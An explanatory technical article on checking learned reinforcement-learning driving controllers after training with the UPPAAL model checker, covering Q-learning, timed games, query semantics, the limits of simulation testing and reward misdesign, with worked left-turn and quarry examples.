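# Checking reinforcement-learning controllers after training: verifying that a learned driving strategy is safe and reaches its goal

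## What does it mean to check a learned controller after training?

A self-driving car turning left at an intersection must cross the path of oncoming traffic without hitting anything, stay on the road, and reach its target lane. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses this left turn as its running example of motion planning, the job of choosing a vehicle's movements from moment to moment. Engineers could write the rules for the turn by hand, or they could use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and learns to choose the actions that led to higher rewards.

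Such training produces a strategy (machine-learning researchers call it a policy), a rule that determines which action or actions the controller may take in each situation. A strategy that causes no collisions in simulation may still cause one later, because the simulated runs cover only some of what can happen at an intersection. Post-verification is meant to catch such failures. After training, engineers freeze the strategy, place it in a formal model of the car and its surroundings, and run a model checker, a program that explores every behaviour the model permits. The checker either confirms that every behaviour in the model meets the requirement or returns one that breaks it.

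### Learning from simulated runs

A state describes the situation at one moment. In CommonUppRoad, the car's state consists of two coordinates, an orientation, a velocity and an acceleration, and the other vehicles have their own states. An action is something the controller can do next, such as braking or steering left. A reward is a number the simulator returns after the action, for example a positive one for reaching the exit lane or a negative one for a crash. An episode is one simulated run from a starting state to a time limit, and it can end early if the car arrives or crashes.

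Q-learning, an algorithm by the computer scientist Christopher Watkins, keeps a score for every pair of a state and an action that has come up so far. After each step of an episode it corrects one score:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state the car was in, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the state that followed. The term with the maximum is the highest current score for any action in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count; at zero, only the immediate reward matters. The square bracket is the difference between the estimate from this step of the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and the old score, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the old score.

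Suppose the car waits while an oncoming vehicle is still far off. This pair of state and action has a score of 40, waiting earns a reward of −1, and the best score in the next state is 80. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new score is 40 + 0.5 × (−1 + 72 − 40), or 55.5. The update has moved some of the later state's value back one step. Over many episodes, such updates spread the reward for arriving to decisions made long before it.

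The scores have a target. Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems*, give it as the Bellman optimality equation:

$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

The best achievable score of a state-action pair is the immediate reward plus the discounted best score afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes. Watkins proved that Q-learning approaches these values if it samples every pair often enough, but in practice nobody knows how many episodes that takes.

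A toy version of the left turn shows what such scores look like. Let arrival earn 100, a collision −100 and each period of waiting −1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A turn always ends the episode. Waiting takes the car from "oncoming vehicle far" to "oncoming vehicle near", and from there to "road clear", which stays clear. Suppose also that one in ten far-off vehicles in the simulator is fast enough to hit a car that turns in front of it. The target scores are then:

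| State | Wait | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle far | 79.1 | 80 |
| Oncoming vehicle near | 89 | −100 |
| Road clear | 89 | 100 |

The strategy is to take the action with the highest score in each row of the table. The car waits when the other vehicle is near and turns when the road is clear. It also turns when the other vehicle is far, because turning scores 80 and waiting scores 79.1, even though one of these turns in ten ends in a crash and the other nine reach the goal. The strategy is unsafe even though the car has learned exactly the right scores for the rewards.

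Two actions can share the top score. In Gu and colleagues' example of a robot trying to catch a cat, two first moves have equal scores, so the strategy allows both, and any check has to cover both. Real driving has far too many states for a table with one row each, so the learning engine in UPPAAL, the model checker behind CommonUppRoad, divides the range of states into regions. For each action, it stores a decision tree with an estimated score for every region. The controller looks up the current state in every tree and, as with the toy table, takes the action with the highest score.

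### The intersection as a timed game

A model checker needs a model with an exact meaning and cannot work on a simulator's raw output. In UPPAAL, that model is a network of timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations joined by edges, with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Conditions on a location limit how long the system may stay there, and conditions on an edge determine when it may leave along that edge.

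A timed game divides the edges between two players: the controller, which chooses the controllable actions, and the environment, which chooses the uncontrollable ones. At the intersection, the car controls its own accelerating, braking and steering, but not the movements of other vehicles. The environment can also control timing. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples from 2022, a car takes 60 to 65 time units to drive between two points. The car decides to set off, but the environment determines when it arrives within that window.

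The same game is used for learning and for checking, but its uncontrollable actions are treated differently in each. In *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, a 2022 paper on autonomous quarry machines, Gu, Jensen and colleagues assign probabilities to these actions during learning, because a simulator has to draw its next event from some distribution. For the check, they drop the probabilities and treat every uncontrollable action the model allows as possible, as though an opponent were free to pick it. In the toy example, the fast oncoming vehicle appears in one in ten training episodes. The check considers only whether the vehicle can appear, so the result would be the same if it had appeared in one training episode in a million.

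Model checking automatically explores all behaviours of a formal model to decide whether a requirement holds. The requirements are statements about runs over time. For the left turn, the requirements are that no run contains a collision or a departure from the road, and that every run eventually reaches the destination. UPPAAL has a compact query language for such statements.

A method is sound if whatever it declares correct is correct with respect to the model. A method for constructing strategies is complete if it finds a correct strategy whenever one exists. UPPAAL can construct a safe strategy without learning by searching the whole game. Gu and colleagues point out that this search is both sound and complete, so if it finds no safe strategy, the model contains none. Q-learning by itself is neither sound nor complete. Following it with an exhaustive check makes the method sound, because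 the check rejects every faulty strategy, but the method is still incomplete, because training can fail repeatedly even when a correct strategy exists. The quarry paper states that its method gives up completeness in order to handle more machines than a full search of the game can.

A sound proof also covers only the model. If the modelled car brakes better than the real one, the proof may not hold for the real car.

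### From a frozen strategy to a verdict

The procedure starts with training, which in the 2022 work ends after a set number of rounds or simulator runs. Freezing the strategy then fixes the scores and stops random exploration, so a given state always yields the same top-scoring action or actions.

The checker then explores the game and the strategy together. In each state where the car has several controllable actions, it looks up their scores and follows only the action with the best score, or all of the best actions if there is a tie. It follows every choice the environment can make. In the toy example, the checker reaches the state with the far-off vehicle, where the strategy turns. It explores both a slow and a fast oncoming vehicle, reaches a collision, and returns that run as a counterexample.

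If every run had met the requirements, the engineers would have accepted the strategy. Gu and colleagues also use a pass to shrink the strategy. They have the checker mark each state-action pair it visits, then delete the unmarked pairs from the table. In their quarry case study, this cut strategies to as little as 0.05% of their original size and kept the verified properties intact. After a failure, engineers usually train for longer and check again, but Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining changes the strategy everywhere and can introduce new failures.

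Testers also look for problems in a finished controller, but they do so by running it a finite number of times, in simulation or on the road. A crash in a test is as informative as a counterexample from a model checker. A thousand runs without a crash are much weaker evidence than a pass from the model checker, since the next run may be the one with the fast vehicle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) argues for verifying policies after training and before deployment because empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. Road tests do have the advantage of using the real car.

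Another approach, which CommonUppRoad also offers, restricts the actions during learning. UPPAAL first searches the game for all safe state-action pairs, and Q-learning may then choose only among those. Researchers call this set of permitted pairs a shield. A strategy learned with a shield needs no later check for collisions, but it must still be checked for reaching the destination, since a car can stay safe by waiting at the intersection forever. Shielding requires a full search at the start, which post-verification tries to avoid.

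Monitoring in operation happens later still. A monitor runs alongside the controller while the car is driving, and some versions replace or reject an action that looks unsafe. A monitor deals only with the current run and has to respond in time, whereas post-verification covers all runs of the model, finishes before the car drives, and has no real-time deadline. The two can easily be combined.

### Where the method came from

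Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark and Mälardalen University in Sweden developed the tools for this. In 2015 the Aalborg group presented a version of UPPAAL that let users save a strategy under a name and then run further queries on the model under that strategy. In *Uppaal Stratego*, David, Jensen and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which four people share one newspaper. They compute a strategy that gets one reader, Kim, to a plane within the hour, then query the model under that strategy and find that another reader, Marius, cannot also make it.

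The 2015 tool could also learn strategies, but it could not check those exhaustively. Its symbolic checker needed the whole strategy expressed as constraints on clock values, and only a full search of the game produced strategies in that form. For a learned strategy, users had to rely on statistical estimates from simulated runs.

Gu and colleagues at Mälardalen began to close this gap with a method called MCRL (model checking plus reinforcement learning). Rong Gu's list of *Selected Publications* dates the first conference paper to 2020. The problem came from Volvo Construction Equipment, which wanted plans for autonomous trucks and wheel loaders in a quarry. The first version was rather improvised. UPPAAL simulated the machines and wrote the rewards to text files, a separate program turned the files into a score table, and an extra automaton, the "conductor", brought the table back into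 the model and controlled the machines.

The 2022 version, written jointly with Aalborg, removed the conductor. Gu and colleagues describe extending the checker so that it reads the score table directly at each choice between controllable actions. They also combined simulation with learning, so that each round of simulation favoured the actions that had scored well so far. The exhaustive check covered learned strategies whose tables contain no clock variables, which was enough for the quarry because decisions there depend on which tasks are finished. A second method from the same year, MoCReL, added strategy compression and support for tasks that require several machines to cooperate and tasks triggered by an event.

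CommonUppRoad applied the method to road traffic in 2024. It connects UPPAAL to CommonRoad, an open-source collection of driving scenarios, almost 4,000 of them taken from real traffic, and automatically translates a scenario into a timed game. In the experiments, strategies that came from learning alone were checked and retrained with more episodes until they passed. Later that year, *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) moved some of the checking to before training, to avoid wasting hours on episodes when the model contains no valid plan or the sensors are too inaccurate for one.

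Work on the UPPAAL tools has continued since, mostly in other directions. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) is about computing compact shields for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, so it belongs with the methods that restrict actions in advance. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connect the model checker to a large language model, which drafts models and queries from a user's description, while UPPAAL does the verification. One of their seven case studies involves a learned controller for the outlet of a storm-water pond. They evaluated it with 1,000 simulated runs rather than an exhaustive check, and estimated the chance of an overflow within a day at 5.5%, give or take 3.9 percentage points.

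## Why does success in simulation not prove that a strategy is safe?

The only evidence for the storm-water controller was a set of 1,000 simulated runs. In their 2022 paper on compressing strategies, Gu and colleagues give three reasons why such runs do not prove that a strategy learned by Q-learning is safe. First, the scores reach their correct values only in the limit, and nobody knows when they are close enough. Second, random simulation can miss rare events, even with a very large number of runs. Third, whoever writes the reward often has to trade safety against performance, so the best-scoring strategy may be faster but carry some risk of failure. More training helps with unfinished scores, helps less with rare events, and does not fix a reward that makes crashing worthwhile.

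### What the convergence theorem assumes

One reply is that Q-learning provably converges. It does, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the proof in full. They assume that rewards are bounded and that a table holds a separate score for every state-action pair. They also assume that the learning rate for each pair shrinks at a suitable pace:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

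Here $\alpha_i$ is the learning rate at the $i$-th update of that pair. Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition is that training tries every action in every state infinitely often. They admit that this may look strong, but say no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

No finite training run meets that condition, because every pair's count is still finite when training stops. The theorem gives no bound on how wrong the scores are at that point.

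The condition on learning rates also matters in practice. If the rate stays at 0.5, as in the previous section's worked update, the sum of squares is infinite and the condition fails. In the toy left turn, turning in front of a far-off vehicle has a correct score of 80 and waiting has 79.1. One crash drops the score for turning to −10, and three successful turns then raise it to 45, 72.5 and 86.25, above the score for waiting. The car will wait if the engineers freeze the strategy just after a crash but turn if they freeze it three successful turns later, so its safety depends on when training stops.

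The 1992 theorem also assumes that scores are stored in a table, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly when they are stored in other ways. UPPAAL's learning engine groups many states into one region, and the quarry strategies omit clocks, so situations with different clock values share a row. The theorem does not directly cover either arrangement.

There are also newer results about finite training. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present the best current bound for Q-learning from a single stream of experience. To bring every score within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value with high probability, it is enough to train for a number of steps of the order of

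$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The quantity $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps that training spends on the least-visited state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly how many steps the process takes to forget where it started. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the least-visited pair comes up once in a million steps. The first term alone is then 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 10², or a trillion steps. A matching lower bound exists for the first term, so a cleverer proof would not bring the worst case down.

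To apply the bound, an engineer would have to know $\mu_{\min}$, which is hardly realistic for a busy intersection. The bound also assumes that training follows one fixed way of choosing actions that visits every state-action pair. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that training data often leave out actions that look clearly bad, in which case $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. UPPAAL's training increasingly favours actions that have scored well, so it fits the assumption badly.

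Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a more basic limit for requirements of the form "always" and "eventually". Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that can lead to the goal and one that can lead to a trap, and does not know which is which. Each press works with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. After $N$ presses, the chance that anything has happened is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. However large $N$ is, a small enough $p$ makes that chance negligible, and then the agent can only guess which button to press. So no finite amount of experience guarantees a nearly optimal strategy for reaching the goal, or for avoiding the trap, unless the learner knows something about $p$ beforehand.

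The result applies to requirements over unlimited time. Yang and colleagues show that guarantees are possible for requirements that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as having no collision in the next ten. A model checker also avoids the problem, because it reads the possible transitions from the model instead of inferring them from samples.

### How many clean runs are enough?

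Suppose a frozen strategy crashes in 1 episode in 10,000. Each episode has a 0.9999 chance of ending without a crash, so a tester who runs 1,000 independent episodes has a 0.9999^1000 chance, or about 90%, of seeing no crashes.

The same reasoning, turned round, gives a bound on the failure rate. Let $p$ be the unknown chance of a failure in one run. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the bound lies where

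$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. So after $n$ runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

| Episodes run | Chance of no crash if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound on the rate if every run is clean |
|---|---|---|
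| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 33,333 |

However many simulated runs finish without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate stays above zero. After a million crash-free left turns, the 95% upper bound is still about three crashes per million turns, and a large fleet might make a million left turns in a day.

Multiplying the same probability $n$ times is valid only if the runs are independent, use the same frozen strategy and draw the other vehicles' behaviour from the same distribution. A hundred near-identical replays of one recorded traffic scene give little more evidence than one run. Training episodes can't be counted as runs either, because the strategy was changing during them. The bound also applies to real driving only if the simulator's distribution matches conditions on the road.

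A crash-free test is weaker evidence of safety if engineers kept retraining until they got one. Suppose every strategy they produce crashes in 3 out of 1,000 episodes on average. Each strategy then has about a 5% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a crash. After 20 independent attempts, there is about a 64% chance that at least one strategy has passed, and the engineers will keep it even though it is no safer than the others.

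*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) notes that plain random testing may find no failure in a learned controller even after as many episodes as training used. It describes one remedy, which is to begin by replaying every situation in which the controller failed during training, but this cannot reveal kinds of failure that never occurred in training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) states that when failures are extremely rare, no technique that relies on plain random sampling will provide the necessary guarantees.

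### The quarry strategies that looked nearly perfect

The autonomous-quarry experiments of Gu and colleagues provide an example of this gap. In one of their models, game6-B, a wheel loader, three trucks and five crushers have to move a set amount of stone, and their tasks take variable amounts of time. The researchers trained strategies on 100 to 500 simulated runs, then used further simulation to estimate how likely each strategy was to reach the goal. They repeated this ten times for each training length. The estimates were always above 97%, with a standard deviation of zero.

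Yet game6-B never yielded a strategy that passed the exhaustive check, even after 100,000 training runs. The high estimates and the failed check at 100,000 runs belong to different strategies, so the experiment does not show that any single strategy both had a high estimate and failed the check. It does show that even when short training looks almost perfect on a model, training hundreds of times longer can still fail to produce a strategy that passes. In two harder variants with smaller trucks, the estimates rose with more training, but in game6-B they stayed flat, so the simulations gave no sign that anything was missing.

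The likelier explanation for this result is that failures were rare, since the success rate was above 97%. The requirement was that every run reaches the goal, so a single permitted run that gets stuck violates it, however unlikely that run is. Gu and colleagues instead say that reaching the goal had become a rare event, which makes extra runs nearly useless, but this is hard to reconcile with the success rate.

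Simulation can miss a failing run in at least two ways. First, a state that training never visited has no row in the score table, and by the paper's definition the strategy then allows every action available there, so the checker has to follow all of them. Second, UPPAAL's simulations by default draw each task's duration from a uniform distribution, so some combinations of durations almost never come up. Gu and colleagues prove that the check covers every run the simulation can produce. It may also cover runs that are extremely unlikely in simulation or cannot occur there at all.

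A failure that is rare in simulation may be common in a real quarry, because the simulator's uniform distribution of durations is a default setting and was not measured there. If a conveyor belt regularly runs slow, a combination of durations that the simulator almost never draws could come up every day. Some failures are harmless because they have almost no chance of happening, such as one that requires two trucks to finish at exactly the same instant.

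### Rewards that make a crash worthwhile

Rewards can lead to an unsafe strategy even when no rare event goes unseen. The toy car still turned although its scores were exactly right, because a score is an average, and an average can be good even when some runs end in a crash.

In the toy left turn, let $q$ be the chance that a far-off vehicle is fast enough to hit the car. Turning then has an expected score of $100(1-q) - 100q$, or $100 - 200q$, and waiting has a score of 79.1. Turning scores higher whenever $q$ is below about 10.5%. A larger collision penalty lowers that threshold, but never to zero. If one far-off vehicle in 10,000 is fast, the penalty has to exceed about 209,000 for waiting to score higher, compared with a reward of 100 for arriving. If one in a million is fast, it has to exceed about 21 million.

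Published driving rewards are nowhere near such figures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could make this comparison, seven gave the drive that crashed the higher total reward.

They then asked how much risk each reward would accept. For a given reward function, they looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

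$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a trip. With 100 for arriving, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, the toy reward ranks the crash below the parked car, as it should. But it breaks even at $p = 0.5$, so it favours driving even if nearly every second trip ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards, one of which came from a racing video game, demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious of them would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that.

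Designers sometimes set a low crash penalty deliberately. A car that has barely learned to drive crashes often, and if the penalty is heavy, it may learn not to move.

### Two mistakes with a robot and a cat

A reward can also be wrong in a plainer sense. Gu and colleagues return to their robot that is trying to catch a cat, and suppose that the cat will stay where it is for $N$ minutes. They define

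$$x = \text{time} - \text{caught} \times \text{REWARD}$$

where "caught" is 1 if the robot has the cat and 0 if not. The smaller $x$ is, the better. UPPAAL has one command for minimising such a quantity and another for maximising it, and their first example of a mistake is to pick the wrong one. Let REWARD be 1,000 and a run last 100 minutes. A catch after 20 minutes gives −980, while wandering about until the end gives 100. If the engineers maximise $x$, training still runs normally and fills in a score table, but the best strategy is now to waste as much time as possible and never catch the cat. At least this mistake shows up in the first simulation anyone watches.

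Leaving out the deadline is harder to spot. Nothing in $x$ depends on $N$, so a catch after the cat should have left still earns the full reward. Say that $N$ is 30 and the robot has two routes. The direct one takes 10 minutes four times out of five and 50 minutes otherwise, for an average of 18, and the roundabout one always takes 28. The averages of $x$ are −982 and −972, so the robot takes the direct route and misses the deadline one time in five. Gu and colleagues' correction is to pay the reward only for a catch in time:

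$$x = \text{time} - \text{caught} \times (\text{time} \le N) \times \text{REWARD}$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The direct route now averages −782 and the roundabout one −972, so the robot chooses the roundabout route, which is always in time. But in this example, the corrected formula gives the right answer only when REWARD is above 50. With a REWARD of 40, the averages are −14 and −12, and the robot goes back to the direct route.

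Gu and colleagues add that a strategy can fail even when its designers avoid both mistakes, because training covered too few states or because the model violates a requirement that nobody put into the reward. For instance, neither version of $x$ includes any information about obstacles. If the quickest route to the cat clips an obstacle, the robot loses no reward by taking it, and the engineers will find out only if they use the checker to test for collisions separately.

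## Which queries are put to the strategy, and what does each answer claim?

In CommonUppRoad, one query covers collisions and leaving the road, and another covers arrival. Engineers first run a learning query, which trains a strategy and saves it under a name. Gu's 2024 paper writes it like this:

```
strategy reach = maxE(rf)[<=MAXT]{dv1,...}->{cv1,...}: <> time>=MAXT
```

They then run two checks on the model, with the car following the saved strategy:

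```
A[] !collide() && !offroad() under reach
A<> goal() under reach
```

### Reading the queries symbol by symbol

In the learning query, `strategy reach =` saves the learned strategy as `reach`. `maxE(rf)` maximises the expected value of the reward `rf`. `[<=MAXT]` ends each episode after at most `MAXT` time units. The braces list what the strategy can observe. UPPAAL uses the variables in the first pair as they are and divides the range of those in the second pair into regions. After the colon, `<> time>=MAXT` means "at some point, `time` is at least `MAXT`", where `time` is a clock that the model never resets.

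That last condition can also be `<> goal()`, which Gu describes for learning with a shield. In their 2022 paper on compressing strategies, Gu and colleagues prefer the clock because learning uses only the runs that satisfy the condition, so `<> goal()` would discard every run that never reaches the goal, along with its penalties. UPPAAL's documentation now lists the goal condition as deprecated and recommends the clock.

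The learning query does not forbid collisions, but the checks do. `A` means "on all runs", `[]` "in all states of the run", `!` "not" and `&&` "and". `under reach` limits the car to the actions that the strategy prefers. The safety query therefore means "on all runs, in all states, the car is not colliding and is not off the road, provided it follows `reach`". The goal query uses `<>`, which means "in at least one state of the run". The whole query means "on all runs, there is a state in which the car is at its goal, provided it follows `reach`".

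The `under reach` ending is easy to forget. Without it, the checker considers every action the model allows the car to take, including driving into the vehicle ahead. In a cruise-control example on UPPAAL's website, the query `A[] distance > 5` fails for this reason when written without a strategy.

UPPAAL begins every run in the model's initial state, so a passing result does not cover a car that starts ten metres further back unless the model lets the environment choose the starting point.

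### How the model decides what counts as a collision

`collide()`, `offroad()` and `goal()` are functions in the model's code. UPPAAL evaluates them in the initial state and after each complete transition, so it can miss something that happens between two transitions.

CommonRoad builds its roads from short stretches of lane, each with a left and a right boundary made of points joined by straight lines. As Gu and colleagues describe it, `offroad()` treats the car as a rectangle or polygon, estimates where its corners are and tests whether they lie inside the lanes. The car's orientation matters as well as its position. If a car of length $L$ and width $W$ has its centre on the middle line of a straight lane and points at an angle $\theta$ to it, its outermost corners lie at a distance of

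$$\tfrac{L}{2}\sin\theta + \tfrac{W}{2}\cos\theta$$

from that line. Take a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide in a single lane 3.5 metres wide, so that the boundary is 1.75 metres from the middle. At an angle of 20 degrees, the corners are 1.62 metres out and the car is on the road. At 25 degrees they are 1.77 metres out, and `offroad()` returns true although the centre of the car has not moved. Testing only the corners does leave a gap, since the kerb on the inside of a tight bend can cut across the side of the car between two corners.

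`collide()` covers each vehicle with a row of circles and computes the smallest distance between a circle centre on one vehicle and a circle centre on the other. If that distance is below a preset margin, the function reports a collision.

The meaning of the safety query depends on the margin. Suppose three equal circles cover the car above, with centres 1.5 metres apart. Each circle needs a radius of 1.17 metres to reach the corners of its third of the car. Two such cars cannot touch if their nearest centres are at least 2.34 metres apart, so a margin of 2.35 metres catches every contact. With this margin, the check also reports a collision when the cars pass side by side with half a metre between them, because their centres are then 2.3 metres apart. A failed check may therefore mean only that the cars came too close. A margin of 2 metres removes that false alarm but misses two parallel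 cars that touch corner to corner, so a passed check does not rule out contact.

`goal()` returns true when the car reaches the goal region from the scenario file. Unless the function also checks speed, a car that drives through the region without stopping counts as having reached its goal.

### Four operators on one left turn

UPPAAL combines `A` or `E` with `[]` or `<>`, where `E` means "on at least one run". To compare the four combinations, suppose that `reach` turns left in front of any oncoming vehicle that is far away, and that the model allows this vehicle three behaviours:

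- It is slow, so the car completes the turn and parks at its destination.
- It is fast and hits the car, and both stay where they are.
- It breaks down in the middle of the intersection before the car sets off, and the car waits at the line forever.

| Query, under `reach` | Holds if | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| `A[] !collide()` | no run contains a collision | No, because of the fast vehicle |
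| `E[] !collide()` | at least one run is free of collisions throughout | Yes, with the slow vehicle or the broken-down one |
| `A<> goal()` | every run reaches the goal | No, because of the fast vehicle and the broken-down one |
| `E<> goal()` | at least one run reaches the goal | Yes, with the slow vehicle |

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* reduces these four to two. `A[] p` is the same as `not E<> not p`, so the checker proves that the car never collides by searching for a reachable state with a collision and finding none. `A<> p` is the same as `not E[] not p`, so refuting it requires a whole run that avoids the goal. Such a run may go on forever, get stuck, or let time pass with nothing else happening.

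A carelessly built model can fail the goal query for a reason unrelated to driving. If a location has no time limit, the automaton may stay in it forever, and such a run never reaches the goal. CommonUppRoad's models include a timer that forces a step at the end of every period.

The two operators with `E` make much weaker claims, because they require only one suitable run, possibly one in which the other vehicles happen to cooperate. Gu and colleagues checked `E[] !collide() && !offroad()` on ten converted traffic scenarios without any strategy, and it held in all of them. Each model therefore contains a run in which the car neither collides nor leaves the road, but the car could be standing still throughout that run.

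In UPPAAL, `E<>` means only "possibly", so an engineer who wants a guarantee that the goal is reached has to write `A<>`. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* obscures this difference when it explains `E<> goal under Safe` as checking that the goal "is eventually satisfied" under the strategy.

### Why a strategy has to pass both checks

A car that never leaves its parking space can pass the safety query, unless the model lets another vehicle drive into it, because `collide()` takes no account of fault. In the cruise-control example, the car must stay more than 5 distance units behind the vehicle in front. UPPAAL found a strategy that guarantees this, but according to the example's commentary, the car may still stay at home or even drive backwards. Its average distance from the vehicle ahead was 138 units, and fell to 24 after UPPAAL used learning to pick the actions that kept it close.

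The goal query, `A<> goal()`, has the opposite weakness. It requires only that the car reaches its goal at some point in every run, regardless of what happens before then. If the model lets a car keep driving after a crash, a strategy that hits another vehicle on every trip can still satisfy the query.

Some driving simulators, such as the one in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), let vehicles continue after they collide or leave the road. This simulator gives a reward of 1 for arriving and deducts 0.75 for each collision, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying put. A timed game with the same rule would need the safety query to reject a strategy that crashes and then arrives.

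The same problem affects one of the queries that Gu recommends running before training:

```
E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()
```

An `E<>` query requires only one state in which all three parts of the query hold, so a car that crashed earlier, drove on and is now at its goal satisfies it. Gu takes a positive answer to mean that a path exists on which the car reaches its destination safely, which is right only if the model stops the car at a collision. A simple fix is to replace the first two parts of the query with `!crashed`, where `crashed` is a new variable that the model sets to true at the first collision or departure from the road and never resets.

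### Safe until the goal, and in time

The two checks together require slightly more than a passenger needs, because `A[]` also covers everything after arrival. The safety query fails if the model keeps running after the trip ends and the car rolls off the end of the mapped road.

For the weaker requirement, UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* gives `A[ safe U goal ]`, read "safe until goal", which means that every run reaches the goal and stays safe until then. `A[ safe W goal ]`, with a "weak until", also accepts runs that stay safe forever without reaching the goal, so a car that stays safely parked satisfies it.

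These two forms belong to queries that begin with `control:`, with which UPPAAL searches the whole game and constructs a strategy. UPPAAL's grammar for checking an existing strategy does not include them. Engineers can express the same requirement with another variable, `arrived`, which the model sets to true when `goal()` first holds and never resets:

```
A[] (arrived || (!collide() && !offroad())) under reach
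A<> arrived under reach
```

Here `||` means "or". The first line alone is equivalent to the weak until, and the two lines together to "safe until goal".

The `control:` query `strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()` differs from the safety query only at its start and end. If its answer is no, the model contains no safe strategy at all, whereas a failed safety query, which checks only `reach`, rules out only that strategy.

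Neither "until" nor `A<>` sets a time limit, so a car that reaches its goal after three hours passes. To add a deadline, engineers put a clock into the predicate:

```
A<> (goal() && time<=60) under reach
```

UPPAAL's website has an example in which a traveller must get from Aalborg to Sydney. The traveller packs for up to 2 minutes and can then cycle, drive or take an unreliable train. Cycling takes 42 to 45 minutes, while driving usually takes about 20 but can take up to 140 in heavy traffic. Always driving meets the requirement to arrive eventually on every run, but not the requirement to arrive within 60 minutes. Always cycling meets both.

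UPPAAL learned one strategy for arriving quickly, which relied mainly on the car. It averaged 15.4 minutes and had an estimated 94% chance of arriving within the hour. UPPAAL used exhaustive search to construct another strategy for meeting the one-hour deadline. That strategy averaged about 33 minutes, and the exhaustive check confirmed that it always arrives in time.

Gu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that engineers can check such a deadline even if the strategy does not observe any clock. The strategy then cannot react to the time, so the reward has to steer learning towards actions that are fast enough. In the travel example, the strategy could not wait ten minutes for a train and then switch to the bicycle unless the model also counted the minutes in an ordinary variable.

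### What "never" covers when the model resets

`MAXT` limits the length of training episodes, but the two checks contain no time limit. If the model runs past `MAXT`, the checker explores situations later than training could reach, and the strategy may have no scores for them. Engineers therefore usually build a time limit into the model as well.

CommonUppRoad's first experiment limited time to ten units to keep the models small. Each model returned to its initial state when the time reached ten, so "never collides" means "does not collide within ten time units of the start". A car that is about to hit a stationary lorry when the tenth unit ends counts as not having collided.

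The reset acts as a deadline for the goal query, `A<> goal()`, which can pass only if every round reaches the goal within ten time units. If a round ends before the car arrives, the environment can repeat the same choices in every later round, because the strategy is frozen and the reset restores the same initial state. This produces an endless run that never reaches the goal, so the query fails. This reasoning assumes that the reset restores everything that affects behaviour, including every variable the strategy observes.

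If a strategy passes both checks, every round reaches the goal before the reset and no round contains a collision, so the checks cover the whole trip despite the short horizon. This works only for short trips. In the ten-unit experiment, Gu and colleagues placed the cars close enough to their goals to arrive in time. In their second experiment, where they checked learned strategies, they varied both the time limit and the distance to the goal.

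### What current versions of UPPAAL support

According to UPPAAL's feature list, version 5 combines exhaustive checking, game solving, statistical estimation and learning in one program. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* lets users add `under` and a strategy's name to any of the four operators. Its grammar does not distinguish learned strategies from constructed ones, unlike the 2015 tool's grammar. *Syntax of Statistical Queries* also lets users add `under` and a strategy's name to simulations and probability estimates.

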